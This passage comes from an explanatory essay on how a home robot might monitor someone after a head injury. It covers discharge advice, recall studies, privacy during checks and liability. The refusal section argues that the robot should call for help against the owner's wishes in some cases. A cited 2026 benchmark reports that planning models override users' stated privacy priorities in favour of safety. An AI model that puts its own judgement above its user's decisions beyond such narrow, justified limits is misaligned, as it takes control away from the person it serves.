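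A staffed centre can do things a robot can't, such as calming the person or judging whether a confused answer is a joke. But in all four physical emergencies in the report, the person called out, which someone with a growing bleed may be unable to do. News reports of rescues also leave out anyone who stayed silent, so they can't show how often these services miss an emergency.

The radar sensor due in Europe in 2027 alerts relatives when a person doesn't reply, but only immediately after a fall. A designer could combine the two approaches by giving the centre a copy of the deferral record, so its staff know when to expect a result and can act if none arrives.

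### Written advice and what people remember

Doctors also defer decisions, and they guard against a wrong guess by telling the patient which changes would be dangerous, when these might appear and where to go. They call this safety-netting. NICE's *Suggested written discharge advice cards* (2023) tell adults with a head injury to stay near a telephone for the first 24 to 48 hours. The cards list 12 reasons to return to hospital, including drowsiness that lasts more than an hour when the person would normally be wide awake.

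The card for carers has one extra item, difficulty waking the person up, which the injured person is unlikely to notice. Gloucestershire Hospitals give their leaflet to whoever will be with the person, because someone with a head injury may not be aware that something is wrong.

The robot can take its triggers from these cards, but it should not use their list of usually harmless symptoms, such as dizziness or a mild headache. NICE wrote that list for people hospital staff have already examined, but nobody has examined the 40-year-old.

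People remember little of this advice. For *Recall of discharge advice given to patients with minor head injury*, Heng, Tham and colleagues (2007) telephoned 110 patients or their carers within 48 hours of the patients leaving a Singapore emergency department. On average they could name 1.9 of the nine warning symptoms, and 29% said they had not followed the advice. Printed advice did no better than spoken advice. The researchers couldn't reach another 71 eligible patients, who may have followed the advice even less closely. But someone who can't list the symptoms may still recognise one when it happens, so the average of 1.9 probably understates how useful the advice is.

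A head injury can itself make a patient forget a planned follow-up. Ward, Boughey and colleagues (1992), in *Use of head injury instruction cards in accident centres*, found that a significant number of patients who missed a follow-up clinic did not remember receiving the card that told them about it.

The form of the advice may affect how well people remember it. Hoek, Anker and colleagues (2019) pooled studies of emergency patients with all kinds of conditions in *Patient Discharge Instructions in the Emergency Department and Their Effects on Comprehension*. Correct recall averaged 47% for spoken instructions, 58% for written ones and 67% for video, but the differences could be due to chance. In one of the studies, 94% of patients remembered a single simple instruction to see their family doctor.

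*Implementing evidence-based recommended practices for the management of patients* cites studies in which 36% to 63% of people with a mild brain injury left hospital without written information. Written information can also be incomplete. *Discharge communication practices in pediatric emergency care* reports that leaflets in Scotland for parents of head-injured children listed a median of only 10 of the 20 recommended warning signs.

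If the robot goes through its copy of the list at each check, the person only needs to remember to tell the robot or ring someone if anything feels wrong. The robot can then ask them to repeat this in their own words, a method doctors call teach-back. *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* found that teach-back improved recall and took less than two minutes on average.

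### When the person says not to call

At eleven o'clock the person says, "Don't you dare call anyone." The robot has strong reasons to obey. Adults may refuse medical help even when others think the refusal is foolish. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and an unwise decision is not enough to show that they can't. The person also knows better than the robot how a night in an emergency department would affect them. And if a robot overrides its owner, people will hide their symptoms from it.

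The argument against obeying a refusal is that the injury may be affecting the person's judgement. Under the same Act, a person lacks capacity if a disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, remember or weigh up the relevant information, or to communicate a decision. A bleed or carbon monoxide can cause this. A call also takes away less freedom than it might seem to, because the person can still send the ambulance crew away, and the crew can judge their state of mind far better than a robot can.

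If the robot took this second argument too far, it would treat every refusal as a symptom, and nobody with a bumped head could refuse help. It therefore needs evidence of impairment other than the refusal itself. If the person has just given the date, described the fall and walked steadily across the room, the robot has no such evidence and should respect a refusal of precautionary help. If they are muddled or hard to wake, it should call for help even if they refuse.

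The difficult case is when a red flag gives little indication of whether the person's judgement is impaired. For example, someone may have vomited once but be perfectly lucid and refuse to go to hospital. The robot should explain that vomiting can be a sign of bleeding and ring the advice line so that a trained adviser can talk to them. This still escalates the problem, but leaves the decision about hospital with the person.

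The robot can avoid much of this conflict by agreeing on the triggers for a call in advance. When it first arrives in the home, it can ask the person which findings should lead to a call without further discussion and whom to call first. After a fall, it reads the agreement back and asks the person to confirm it. An agreement made only after the fall is weaker because a concussion may already be affecting the person at 8:03.

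People are entitled to change their minds about an advance agreement. If someone withdraws consent, the robot can ask its usual questions and accept the change if the answers are clear. It should then say which symptoms to watch for and ask if it may still tell the neighbour. It should not accept a withdrawal from someone who is already confused, because the agreement was made for that situation.

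The owner's consent covers only risks to themselves. If carbon monoxide may be spreading to other people in the building, the robot should call for help even if the owner is clear-headed and objects.

### Privacy during hours of checks

An observation period can put a camera and microphone near the person for six hours, perhaps in the bedroom. This may reveal that the person drinks, cries or has a visitor. One of the Korean devices picked up a depressed person's repeated remarks about suicide and notified the monitoring system. The alert may have saved a life, but it also shows that a device listening for calls for help can pick up anything else said nearby.

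The schedule can limit the intrusion. Twelve three-minute checks take 36 minutes, a tenth of the six hours, and between them the robot can wait outside the room, listening only for a fall, vomiting or a call for help. It can ask its questions through the bathroom door. It can also store findings such as "answered in two seconds" instead of video, and tell the neighbour only what they need to know. However, it may miss a stumble between checks, so the person should be able to choose closer watching.

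Current planning software may not follow such choices. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten models of the kind used to plan robots' actions on 8,707 computer-generated household scenes. Each scene offered several reasonable actions that served different values. The models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When the researchers told a model to prioritise a value that conflicted with its usual choice, it picked a suitable action only 13% to 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for random choice.

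The benchmark deliberately leaves out scenes with an overriding safety need, so it can't show what these models would do about a suspected bleed. Its scenes are closer to the quiet part of the evening, when the robot has to decide whether to follow someone into the bedroom. All ten models were fairly small, and larger ones may follow instructions better. Extra training raised one model's score on the conflicting cases from 18% to 78%, but it still got more than a fifth wrong. A designer should therefore put the person's agreement into fixed rules the planner cannot override, rather than into the planner's instructions.

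### Who answers for harm during the wait

If the robot chooses to watch and the person dies of a bleed that would have been caught had it called at once, a person or a company has to answer for the decision, because the robot cannot pay compensation. The manufacturer is the obvious candidate, because it chose the thresholds and the checks. The monitoring centre may be responsible if it ignored an alert, and whoever maintains the robot may be responsible if they left a faulty battery in place. A neighbour who only agreed to keep a phone on should not be held equally responsible, because few neighbours would agree on those terms.

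Making the manufacturer pay for every bad outcome would be simple and would compensate families without a long argument about fault. But if missed bleeds are expensive for the company and needless ambulances cost it nothing, its cheapest policy is to have the robot call after every bump, which would burden ambulance crews and owners. One answer is to pay families from insurance whoever was at fault, and to penalise the company only if its rule was unreasonable or the robot broke it. Kojima and colleagues also see legislation and insurance as important ways to limit the physical harm that robots do, and note that earlier surveys of these robots generally left out what should happen after an accident.

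The deferral record would help settle such cases. If it shows that the robot made every check and found nothing, the question is whether the manufacturer's rule was reasonable. If the 9:30 entry is blank and nobody rang the neighbour, the default call failed. The monitoring centre should keep a copy with the time of each entry, because a company facing a claim should not hold the only evidence.
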